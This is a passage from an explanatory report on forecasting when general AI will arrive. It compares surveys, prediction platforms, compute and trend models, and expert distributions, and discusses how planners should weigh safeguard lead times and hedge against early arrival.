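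The reviewers could judge with some confidence that the July models weren't capable enough to bring about a catastrophe, but that judgment applies only to those models. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own case that a model's relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. If that happened, the strongest reason for calling the risk low would no longer apply to the next model.

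## What forecasts of general AI say and how far they can be trusted

METR's judgement that the risk was low applied only to the models of July 2026, so planners also need some idea of how soon AI will improve. In the opening example, the second official asked forecasters for a date and received three percentages. Forecasters produce such figures in four main ways, and their median dates for general AI have ranged from about 2030 to 2116.

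### How forecasters arrive at a date

The most direct way to forecast general AI is to ask the people who build AI. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers answered questions nearly identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. A respondent might put the chance of reaching a milestone at 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves into one, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of general AI by 2035 at 90%, 10% and 5%. The average is 35% but the middle answer is 10%, and a newspaper could report either figure as what researchers think.

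Anyone who relies on a survey of AI researchers assumes that people who understand current AI systems can predict future ones. But few researchers have practised forecasting, and people who chose the field may be unusually optimistic about it.

*Prediction platforms* such as Metaculus and Manifold take forecasts from anyone and reward accuracy. One common scoring rule penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This discourages exaggeration, because someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to be certain. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median for general AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

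These rewards work less well for distant events. A contract that pays $1 at the end of 2045 if general AI exists by then is worth about 47 cents now to a trader who is certain of winning but could earn 4% a year elsewhere. The platform also has to define general AI narrowly enough for a referee to settle the question. Sarma and colleagues think this makes platform dates earlier than survey dates, because a narrower target is easier to reach. Metaculus has a good record on settled questions, but nobody knows whether that skill carries over to an unprecedented event.

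A *compute-based model* estimates how much computation general AI would need and when developers will be able to afford it. Suppose general AI needs a thousand times as much computation as the largest training run so far, and developers keep increasing their computation fivefold a year, about the recent rate. They would close the gap in a little over four years. If general AI needs a million times as much, they would take between eight and nine years. If growth slows to 50% a year because money or chips run short, even the thousandfold gap would take 17 years to close.

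The amount of computation needed for general AI is the hardest figure to estimate in these forecasts. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra based her estimate partly on how much computation a human brain performs, and got a median arrival date of about 2050. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more, and nobody has shown that a computer with a brain's processing power would be as intelligent as a brain. Analysts who put newer trends into such models get dates around 2030.

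*Trend extrapolation* starts from something already measurable. METR tracks the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time, measured by how long a human professional takes to do it. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and reached nearly five hours in December 2025. At that pace it would reach a 40-hour week in September 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours around the end of 2030. If it doubled every four months, the dates would be December 2026 and late 2028.

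The extrapolation assumes that the trend will continue and that we know what task length would correspond to general AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) consider a narrower milestone, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They write that it is unclear what task length corresponds even to this milestone, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the programmers at AI companies.

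### How to read a distribution

Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought discusses two distributions for when the AI will arrive. One is from Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It rises quickly to a peak in 2028 and then falls slowly, with a 27% chance that the AI will have arrived by the peak. Its median is 2030, and its 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10%, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own distribution has a similar shape but is more spread out, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead.

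Both curves peak early and have a long tail to the right, because the AI can't arrive in the past but could take almost any length of time to come. The peak, or *mode*, therefore falls before the median. The mode is the single most likely year, so it is a natural choice for someone writing one concrete scenario. But it is a poor estimate of the date by which the AI will have arrived, since Kokotajlo thought there was a 73% chance that it would come later.

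The median is better for comparing forecasters or following one forecaster over time, but it doesn't show how unsure they are. Somebody who was certain the AI would arrive between 2029 and 2031 could have the same median as Kokotajlo.

A planner deciding what to build needs to know how likely AI is to arrive much earlier or later than the central forecast. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms: 28% for the term that ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for all later terms. The vaccine plant in the opening example would take twelve years to build, so if begun in early 2026 it would open in 2038. If the dangerous virus-making model arrived together with the AI that Kokotajlo forecasts, the plant would have between a 10% and a 24% chance of being ready in time. Under Ord's distribution, the chance would be about 50%. A planner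 who had heard only "2030" would have assumed that the plant would open too late to be useful.

The two medians are eight years apart partly because Kokotajlo and Ord define the AI they are forecasting differently. Kokotajlo forecasts AI that is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such AI could exist inside one company before anyone outside noticed. Ord forecasts AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that has already doubled the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's date would probably be later even if they agreed about everything else, because an AI would need time to speed up the world's research.

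Ord also argues that disagreement among experts is a reason for a wide distribution, because anyone with a narrow one has to believe that well-informed people who disagree have almost no chance of being right. This argument is good when everyone has seen roughly the same evidence, but weaker when some people know things that others don't, as people inside AI companies now may.

### The revisions of late 2026

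By November 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project had moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In March, Kokotajlo had given a 28% chance of almost the same event over a period one year longer. All the forecasters now also expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

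Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

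They were right to revise a model that had done so badly, but the new dates depend heavily on one uncertain estimate. If the true speed-up is near 1.3, their old model was much less wrong. Outsiders can't determine the true speed-up without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The team also tried several simpler extrapolations, which put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement gives the new dates some support, though at least one of them also relies on data from Anthropic.

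In late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030, a change that the November revision largely reversed. Ord still gave 2038 as his median in July 2026. News reports tend to pass on only part of this range. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a story for a site read by American officials, ran under a headline that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". That is the early end of a distribution, but a reader could easily take it for the middle.

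### One survey, two answers

Forecasts based on the same evidence can also differ by decades depending on the question asked. In the 2023 survey, some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 2047. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their median answer was 2116. AI Impacts notes that the two questions have always produced very different answers.

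The 69-year gap is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation of labour also requires companies to deploy the machines, but the instructions in both cases were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Perhaps respondents pictured translating a paragraph when they read "task" and a surgeon or a head teacher when they read "occupation". Whatever the reason, many researchers can't have had a settled date in mind before they read the question.

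Smaller changes in wording also matter. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same definition in different ways moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. Planners can use the survey to see that researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner, but not to choose a year to plan for. Between 2022 and 2023, the median for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for occupations from 2164 to 2116.

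### Which signals are robust

Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about forecasting as a whole. Their RAND study rates six signals.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computation for training | High | AI needs computation, but computation may not be enough |
| Investment in AI | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and forecasters may share biases |
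| Steady improvement as models grow | Medium | The pattern may break if methods change |
| Forecasts of a specific year | Low | No track record; small changes in assumptions move the date a lot |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Experts in different fields disagree about how fast AI will spread |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date. None of the three highly rated signals gives a year. They show that developers are spending more and that forecasters expect results sooner, which supports preparing earlier than people once thought necessary.

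Two of the high ratings look generous. According to the study itself, the companies that invest most also make the boldest predictions, and a company may invest only because it fears falling behind a rival. The study also notes that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. When a survey, a prediction platform and a model all shift to earlier dates after the same product launch, the shifts are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

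Forecasts of a specific year have a low rating partly because of an older study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which Sarma and colleagues cite. It analysed 95 predictions of general AI and found those by experts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Forecasters tended to place general AI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they wrote. The sample was small, and most old predictions were informal remarks about a vaguely described event, but the result is still a reason not to trust a date just because an expert chose it.

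*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff but only 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff may know more, since they work with systems that the public hasn't seen. But people who expect little from AI seldom join AI companies, and employees profit when investors share their optimism, so the gap alone can't show which group is right.

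### The record on nearer questions

Forecasters have no track record on general AI yet, but they have one on smaller steps towards it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public, *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) and himself. He found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress.

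| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
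| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as advances they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

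The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the problems in September 2026.

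Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. First, progress sped up after 2024, and he had put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he had misjudged how test scores rise. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 20% to 40%. A model that scores 2% looks hopeless, even though five doublings would bring it to 64%.

The comparison has limits. Todd chose the questions, and most measure the same underlying acceleration, so six forecasts that were too slow aren't six independent failures. Developers also work hard to raise scores on well-known tests. The forecasters did better on wider effects. Their errors for revenue and use at work were modest, and most correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high.

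A different choice of predictions gives the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four had failed because the event didn't happen in time. These included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Loud predictions are usually bold ones, so this sample is even less representative than Todd's. The two records are still compatible, because forecasters have recently expected too little of AI on difficult tests, while company leaders have expected it to change ordinary work too soon.

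### When the errors lean one way

If forecasters' errors were random, a planner could average many forecasts and expect most of the errors to cancel. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, and even a small one can spoil a plan. The second official expected DNA order screening to be ready in four years, and the median forecast for the dangerous model was five years. If the true median is a quarter shorter, at three years and nine months, screening will more likely than not come too late. If it is a quarter longer, the only effect is that screening will be ready more than two years early.

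The official might therefore try to correct the forecasts. Most forecasters expected AI to pass the three-hour mark by the end of 2026, about 16 months after Todd joined the forecasting panel in August 2025. AI passed it about eight months after he joined. By that measure, the official should halve every forecast waiting time, which would reduce Ord's median from twelve years to six.

It is more reasonable to raise the probability of early dates somewhat and keep the long tail than to halve the forecasts. Success on tests doesn't translate directly into general AI, and 18 months is a short record. Forecasters have also learned from their errors. Todd says he had corrected his by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate, so halving the new forecasts would make the same correction twice. Over a longer history, the errors were in the opposite direction, as the failed predictions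 in Armstrong and Sotala's study show.

AI systems may help forecast general AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans at traditional forecasting questions, such as who will win the next election. A government could consult them every week at little cost instead of waiting years for another survey. But researchers still have to find out how well they handle other kinds of question, including conditional ones, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Most of the useful questions about general AI are conditional, because its arrival date depends on what governments and companies decide to do.

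### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts of AI can influence the outcome they predict, because AI developers, investors and ministers read them and act on them. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry planned around it, and companies invested to keep up because they expected their rivals to do so. Gordon Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that general AI will arrive soon could work in the same way if it draws money and talent into the field or persuades a government that it must win a race.

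Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that technology leaders and venture capitalists attract investment and make regulation look obsolete by promising to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can check the promise. This criticism is fair for open-ended promises but applies less well to the AI Futures Project, whose forecast for 2027 anyone can check in little more than a year. Company leaders' financial interest is a good reason to pay for independent forecasts, but it doesn't prove their dates wrong. In Todd's comparison, these leaders came closer than the disinterested superforecasters did.

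A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, but in the same article they urge companies to slow down or stop. If companies did so and no superhuman AI researcher appeared in 2027, critics might call the forecast wrong even though its condition had not been met. Ord worries more generally that when a widely reported year passes without the predicted event, people may dismiss everyone who mentioned it, along with warnings that are still sound. Planners should therefore record a forecast's conditions as well as its date.

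### Whether "arrival" is an event

Ord compares general AI to a cloud around a mountain. From the valley, hikers can see that their path leads into the cloud, so they sensibly pack ropes. Higher up, a haze forms and thickens so gradually that they can't agree on when they have entered the cloud. Ord thinks AI has reached the haze. In February 2026, an article in *Nature* argued that existing systems already count as general AI. Ord would set a higher bar, but he accepts that the question is debatable.

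Some researchers object that general AI is not a single level that a system could reach, because AI improves unevenly. A model may write excellent software and still fail at simple physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues reply that this objection doesn't rule out a strict definition. If general AI means expert performance at *every* task, it is clear enough what would count as reaching it, even if progress is uneven. But it is hard to judge how close a system is. One that beats people in 80% of fields could be almost there or decades away, depending on what the other 20% contains.

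A numerical scale doesn't remove this difficulty. *A Definition of AGI* divides general intelligence into ten abilities, and on its scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 had serious gaps, notably in long-term memory, and an average can't show how long developers will need to close them, so its score doesn't mean that just over half the time needed had passed.

Whether general AI has arrived already depends on the definition. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, but its effects on total output and employment were still small. A mathematician could reasonably say that something like general AI had arrived, while a labour economist could reasonably disagree.

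A planner can avoid much of this dispute by asking about one dangerous ability, as the second official did. Testers can find out whether a model can guide an untrained person through making a virus, whatever the model is called. But forecasts about a clearly defined ability can still be wrong. Most of the specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AI to reach expert level in virology years later than it did.

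## Planning from a forecast

The second official needed to know which safeguards had a fair chance of being ready before the virus-making model arrived. A forecast that is wrong by several years can still help with that, because the safeguards on his list took from one to twelve years.

### Lead times and limited money

Computer security shows why spending more can't always shorten a lead time. Security Level 5, the highest grade on a scale for protecting AI models from theft, should withstand the most capable state hackers. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force that wanted American AI companies to have the option of adopting this level within three years. The companies would need new facilities, special hardware and trained staff, so they couldn't wait until the need became urgent. The task force explains its hurry by citing many people's prediction that AI could advance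 toward general AI within one to three years (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*).

Thiergart spoke in May 2025, so the three years end in the spring of 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts before 2028. If they are right, the most dangerous model yet built may well exist before its developer can protect it at this level, even if the task force meets its deadline.

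Chips that record how they are used would take longer. Governments could use them to check whether other countries keep to an agreement on AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and four more years for them to spread. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives shorter estimates of one to three years to add a secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing chips, and two to five years to design new chips and make enough of them to replace the old ones.

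A planner can turn these lead times into odds with Kokotajlo's March forecast, which put the chance of expert-level AI at 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. If engineers start work in January 2027, an add-on that takes two years would have a 72% chance of being ready before expert-level AI, while new chips that take eight years would have a 24% to 37% chance. A government that could afford only one would have good reason to choose the add-on, even if the new chips would be harder to cheat.

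The rule behind this choice is to multiply a project's value by the chance that it is ready in time. The rule assumes that a late project is worth nothing, which is true for some dangers but not others. If a misaligned AI takes control of the world, a safeguard that arrives a year later is useless. But the virus-making model would remain dangerous for as long as people could use it. The official was too quick to drop the vaccine plant because the model would probably exist before the plant opened in twelve years. An attack could come in year thirteen as easily as in year six, and the plant would protect people once it opened.

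### What changes between five years and twenty

A planner who expects advanced AI in five years can name the companies likely to build it and the officials likely to be in charge. If it is twenty years away, both will probably have changed by then. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes three scenarios, in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The table uses these scenarios to compare a near date with a distant one.

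| | About five years away | About twenty years away |
|---|---|---|
| Likely developer | One of today's leading companies, probably American | A Chinese developer as easily as an American one, and perhaps one that doesn't exist yet |
| Kind of system | Probably a descendant of today's models | Perhaps the product of methods nobody has invented |
| People in charge | Mostly today's officials and agencies | People who are now students, in agencies that may not exist yet |
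| Suitable preparations | Emergency plans, agreements with particular companies, safeguards that already work | New institutions and research fields, training, ties with Chinese safety researchers |

For example, a donor who wants legislators to understand AI could support candidates for minor offices. Some of them would rise to important posts over twenty years, but they would hardly have started after two. By contrast, a detailed plan for making today's models safer could be very useful in 2028 and out of date in 2045.

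Toby Ord makes a similar comparison between 2028 and 2035 in his essay for Forethought. In 2028 the United States will probably have the same president, and the main companies and technologies will probably be familiar. By 2035 a financial crash may have ruined today's leading companies, and China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response to American export controls. Nine years before Ord wrote, researchers had not yet published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Anyone preparing for 2035 should therefore rely less on measures designed for today's companies and politicians, and be more open to ideas that would fail today.

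A plan to require chips that record their use could fail at either end of this range. The chips take years to develop, so they would be too late if advanced AI arrived soon. Governments can impose them only while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips, so the plan could also fail if advanced AI arrived late, after many countries had learned to make their own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the total time at six to eight years or more, which leaves essentially no margin. A longer forecast wouldn't be a reason to postpone the work.

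### Ord's advice

Ord warns planners against using uncertainty as an excuse to assume that advanced AI will arrive late, or to wait until experts agree on when it will arrive. Ord doubts that the experts will agree before it arrives, and by then only the bluntest responses will be left.

He advises planners to consider the whole distribution. A planner who prepared only for 2029 to 2033, the most likely presidential term in Kokotajlo's March forecast, would have no protection if AI came earlier. If it came later, the planner would have passed up every project that needed the extra years.

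Ord then recommends *hedging*, which here means giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. Suppose also that money spent preparing for early arrival does three times as much good if AI does arrive early, since few other people have prepared for it.

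- Weight of early arrival: 20% × 3 = 0.6
- Weight of late arrival: 80% × 1 = 0.8

If each doubling of spending on either case buys the same additional protection, the best plan is to divide the money in proportion to these weights. Early arrival then gets 43% of the budget instead of 20%. Late arrival still gets more than half, because the first few projects in a neglected area usually do more good than the hundredth in a crowded one.

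The remaining money can go to slow projects such as founding a research field or training students. In 2009 Ord helped start Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and he thinks that together they have had thousands of times the effect he could have had alone. AI governance hardly existed as a field ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. Someone who had been sure in 2016 that AI would arrive by 2020 would have had little reason to help build the field. These examples were chosen because they succeeded, and many slow projects come to nothing.

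Ord's advice applies most directly to funders and governments, which can pay for fast and slow projects at once. An individual usually has to choose between a slow project, such as writing a book, and a fast one, such as staffing an emergency desk. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little against the early arrival of advanced AI. Professionals who already work on AI risk may have gone too far the other way and started to bet on early arrival.

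### The five-year book

Ord works through one such choice from his own life. After publishing *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, he believed there wasn't time to write another before AI arrived. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If a late book is worth nothing and a timely one keeps its full value, then on average the book is worth

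(1 − 1/5) × full value = 80% of full value

Suppose an author, ignoring AI, would rate the book at 100 and the best alternative, a series of articles this year, at 60. The chance that the book comes too late lowers its rating to 80, so the book is still the better choice. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after this adjustment, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

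He adds a second adjustment, which can matter more than the first. Far fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so work that takes effect today may be worth more. If this raises the value of the articles by half, from 60 to 90, they are worth more than the book.

The result also depends on whose forecast the author believes. A reader who commented on Ord's essay for Forethought puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research within five years at 50%. If that event would make the book pointless, the book's value falls to 50, which is less than the value of the articles even without the second adjustment. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts would reduce the book's value further. Ord's method is sound whichever forecast is right, but his conclusion that the book is worth writing holds only if such AI is fairly unlikely to arrive within five years.

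### Whether early arrival deserves extra weight

In a January note that it describes as rough, Forethought questions the usual reasons for hedging, which are that early arrival is neglected and makes an AI takeover more likely. It points out that a later date would also give people more time to gather money, train researchers and understand the problem. Effective altruism, a charitable movement that funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that pace, its resources would multiply by two to six between 2027 and 2035.

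Preventing a takeover is also worth more if a good future would follow. Two Forethought researchers separately estimated how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover. One rated it 29% better if advanced AI arrived in 2035 rather than 2027, and the other rated it 54% better. The main reason was that a sudden breakthrough in 2027 could leave a handful of people in control. Both rated 2045 lower than 2035, largely because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. On these figures, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. This comparison does not account for how likely each date is.

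The researchers conclude that people who have the right skills and can start at once should mostly plan for advanced AI to arrive early. Funders should plan for arrival closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For work on making society better after a successful transition, the researchers tentatively favour planning for dates around 2045.

Those percentages deserve little weight. The researchers say they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day, and their estimates depend on contested views about which long-term futures are best. The estimates wouldn't help a health minister trying to prevent an epidemic. The distinction between workers and funders is more persuasive because it rests on the ordinary fact that an experienced researcher can start work much sooner than a new institute can.

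Ord's commenter has a better argument for giving extra weight to early arrival. Work aimed at early arrival tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. An emergency plan written for 2028 could be revised for use in 2035, but an institute that opens in 2035 would be too late if AI arrived in 2028. At least for work of this kind, preparing too early therefore does less harm than preparing too late. Another commenter doubts that specialists are hedging as well as Ord believes, because many of them study problems other than alignment as though decades remained and seldom ask how to solve them if AI came in three years.

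### The case that timelines are overrated

Some people who work on AI policy think the debate over when general AI will arrive gets far more attention than it deserves. Surveys and models have already shown that general AI this century is a serious possibility, and another survey is unlikely to persuade anyone who still dismisses it. Most of the useful measures are also the same whether general AI is five or fifteen years away. Developers need better ways to assess risk and coordinate with competitors, and governments need to hire competent staff and begin regulating.

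Advance knowledge may also help less than one would expect. Some staff at OpenAI were confident in 2020 that AI would get much better at producing text and images within two years. They were right, but the forecast didn't help them prepare much. They still had to examine each system when it appeared, because they couldn't foresee its particular risks, and they had to persuade people who had ignored the earlier predictions.

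Campaigners for a pause in AI development go further, arguing that a plan is too fragile if it changes whenever a forecaster moves a date. They have seen people abandon good projects that would have been most useful in 2029, then spend months looking for faster but worse ones. A demand to stop building more powerful systems, by contrast, doesn't depend on exactly how powerful the present ones are.

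Another version of the argument concerns superintelligence:

1. Nobody knows how to build an AI far smarter than people without endangering everyone.
2. Somebody will probably build one within the lifetime of people now alive.
3. The danger is the same whether this happens in five years or in twenty.
4. Researchers can start work on the problem today.
5. People should therefore work on it now, and the date makes no difference.

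The argument works as a reason to care about the problem. Someone who doubts that AI will arrive in five years may still accept that it will arrive in their lifetime, and that is enough to justify some work. But the third premise is doubtful. Twenty years would give researchers more time to make the first premise false, and Forethought's researchers think a takeover is less likely on longer timelines partly for that reason. Even if the danger were the same, the date would affect which work to do, because twenty years might be long enough to train a new generation of scientists and five would not be.

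### Do forecasts persuade anyone?

Defenders of forecasting reply that dates get the attention of officials who have many other problems to deal with. There is little sign of this effect among the public. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth was a control group. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but didn't meaningfully change when they expected the losses to come, or their support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income.

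The experiment is good evidence that telling voters an early date has little effect. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risks, or about officials who spend months on a subject. Some organisations have changed their plans because of a forecast. In 2025, the career advice charity 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence, partly because it thought AI companies could plausibly develop it by 2030 (*We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). But its staff already took AI risk seriously, and forecasts seem better at adding urgency for people who are already concerned than at persuading others to be concerned.

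An official also needs a short version of the forecast that doesn't mislead. In the comments on his essay, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out advanced AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That gives the official a reason to hurry and a reason to keep slower projects going.

### When a new forecast should change a plan

Forecasts help planners decide which systems to prepare for. AI that arrives in two years will probably resemble today's models, so safety methods that work on those models are more likely to be useful if it arrives that soon. A small change in the median forecast rarely matters for planning, but a large change in the chance of very early arrival can.

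How much a forecast matters depends on the project's lead time. The table shows the chance that each safeguard from the opening example would be ready before AI arrives. It uses a simplified model in which AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived, so the chance that it still hasn't arrived halves each time a period equal to the median wait passes.

| Safeguard and lead time | Median 15 years away | Median 6 years away | Median 3 years away |
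|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, 1 year | 95% | 89% | 79% |
| DNA order screening, 4 years | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Vaccine plant, 12 years | 57% | 25% | 6% |

If the median forecast moves from fifteen years to six, identity checks lose very little value, and the government should still introduce them. The critics are right about projects like this. Order screening loses about a quarter of its value, which would seldom change the decision. The vaccine plant loses more than half if it is useful only before the model arrives. The forecast matters even more to a funder considering a project that takes twenty years. The project keeps 10% of its value if AI has a 90% chance of arriving within that time, and 60% if the chance is 40%.

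Emergency measures are more worthwhile when advanced AI is more likely to arrive soon. Suppose a standing crisis team costs £100 million over the next three years and would prevent £300 million of harm if AI arrived in that period. At a 20% chance of arrival, the expected benefit is £60 million, which is less than the team costs. If the chance is 50%, the expected benefit rises to £150 million and the team is worth funding.

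Campaigners are right that nobody should redesign a plan after every new model. But a plan can depend on the date and still be sound, like a farmer's plan to sow different crops in March and in June.

### RAND's division of policies

The RAND study by Sarma and colleagues divides policies by how much they depend on timelines. Some are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through methods unlike today's. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on an assumption about timing. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if transformative AI will come soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it won't. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state such assumptions openly and to reconsider the policies as evidence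 comes in.

This division settles much of the dispute. The critics are right about the first group, since no reasonable forecast would justify leaving a government unable to test AI models. DNA screening also belongs in that group, because it hinders people who make viruses without AI. The defenders of forecasting are right about the second group, because a minister who postpones help for displaced workers is implicitly relying on a forecast.

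The division is less helpful when money or time is short. Every policy in the first group might be worth having, but a government can't start them all this year, and the order depends on when it expects powerful AI. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their recommended preparations wouldn't be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right, and they advise starting at once with whatever people can do quickly. A government that expected powerful AI by 2028 would hire outside testers now, while one that expected it in 2045 could found a national laboratory and train its own testers.

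A popular argument for always preparing for early arrival is that too little preparation does more harm than too much. If advanced AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be enormous, whereas if it arrives in 2050, a government has only hired its experts early. The objection is that excessive caution does harm that is harder to see. Rules written in haste can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage research and hold back useful defences, and nobody can count the inventions that never happened. Taken far enough, the argument for early preparation would also justify almost any amount of spending.

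Sarma and colleagues would assume the shorter of the plausible timelines for security, but not for every kind of policy. They would have governments support research and training continuously, whatever the forecast. Unemployment benefits and retraining could expand when job losses appear in the statistics, but legislators would need years to set up and fund the programmes, so they have to start before the losses do. This compromise is sensible because testing laboratories cost little compared with an epidemic and, unlike a badly written law, remain useful if the forecast is wrong.

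### Early forecasts and the race with China

Critics of early forecasts also charge that people use them to justify racing to build superintelligence, and some people do. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for a national project to stay ahead of China, and relies on lead times much as the second official did. It argues that the country has to make a "bold bet" now because data centres and chip designs take years and nobody can add proper security to them afterwards. The proposed project would also disrupt similar projects by adversaries.

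The general argument for racing needs more than a date:

1. Superintelligence will probably arrive within a few years.
2. The country that builds it first will gain a lasting advantage over the others.
3. China will go on trying to build it whatever the United States does.
4. Coming second would be worse than the extra danger of building it in a hurry.
5. The United States should therefore build it as fast as it can.

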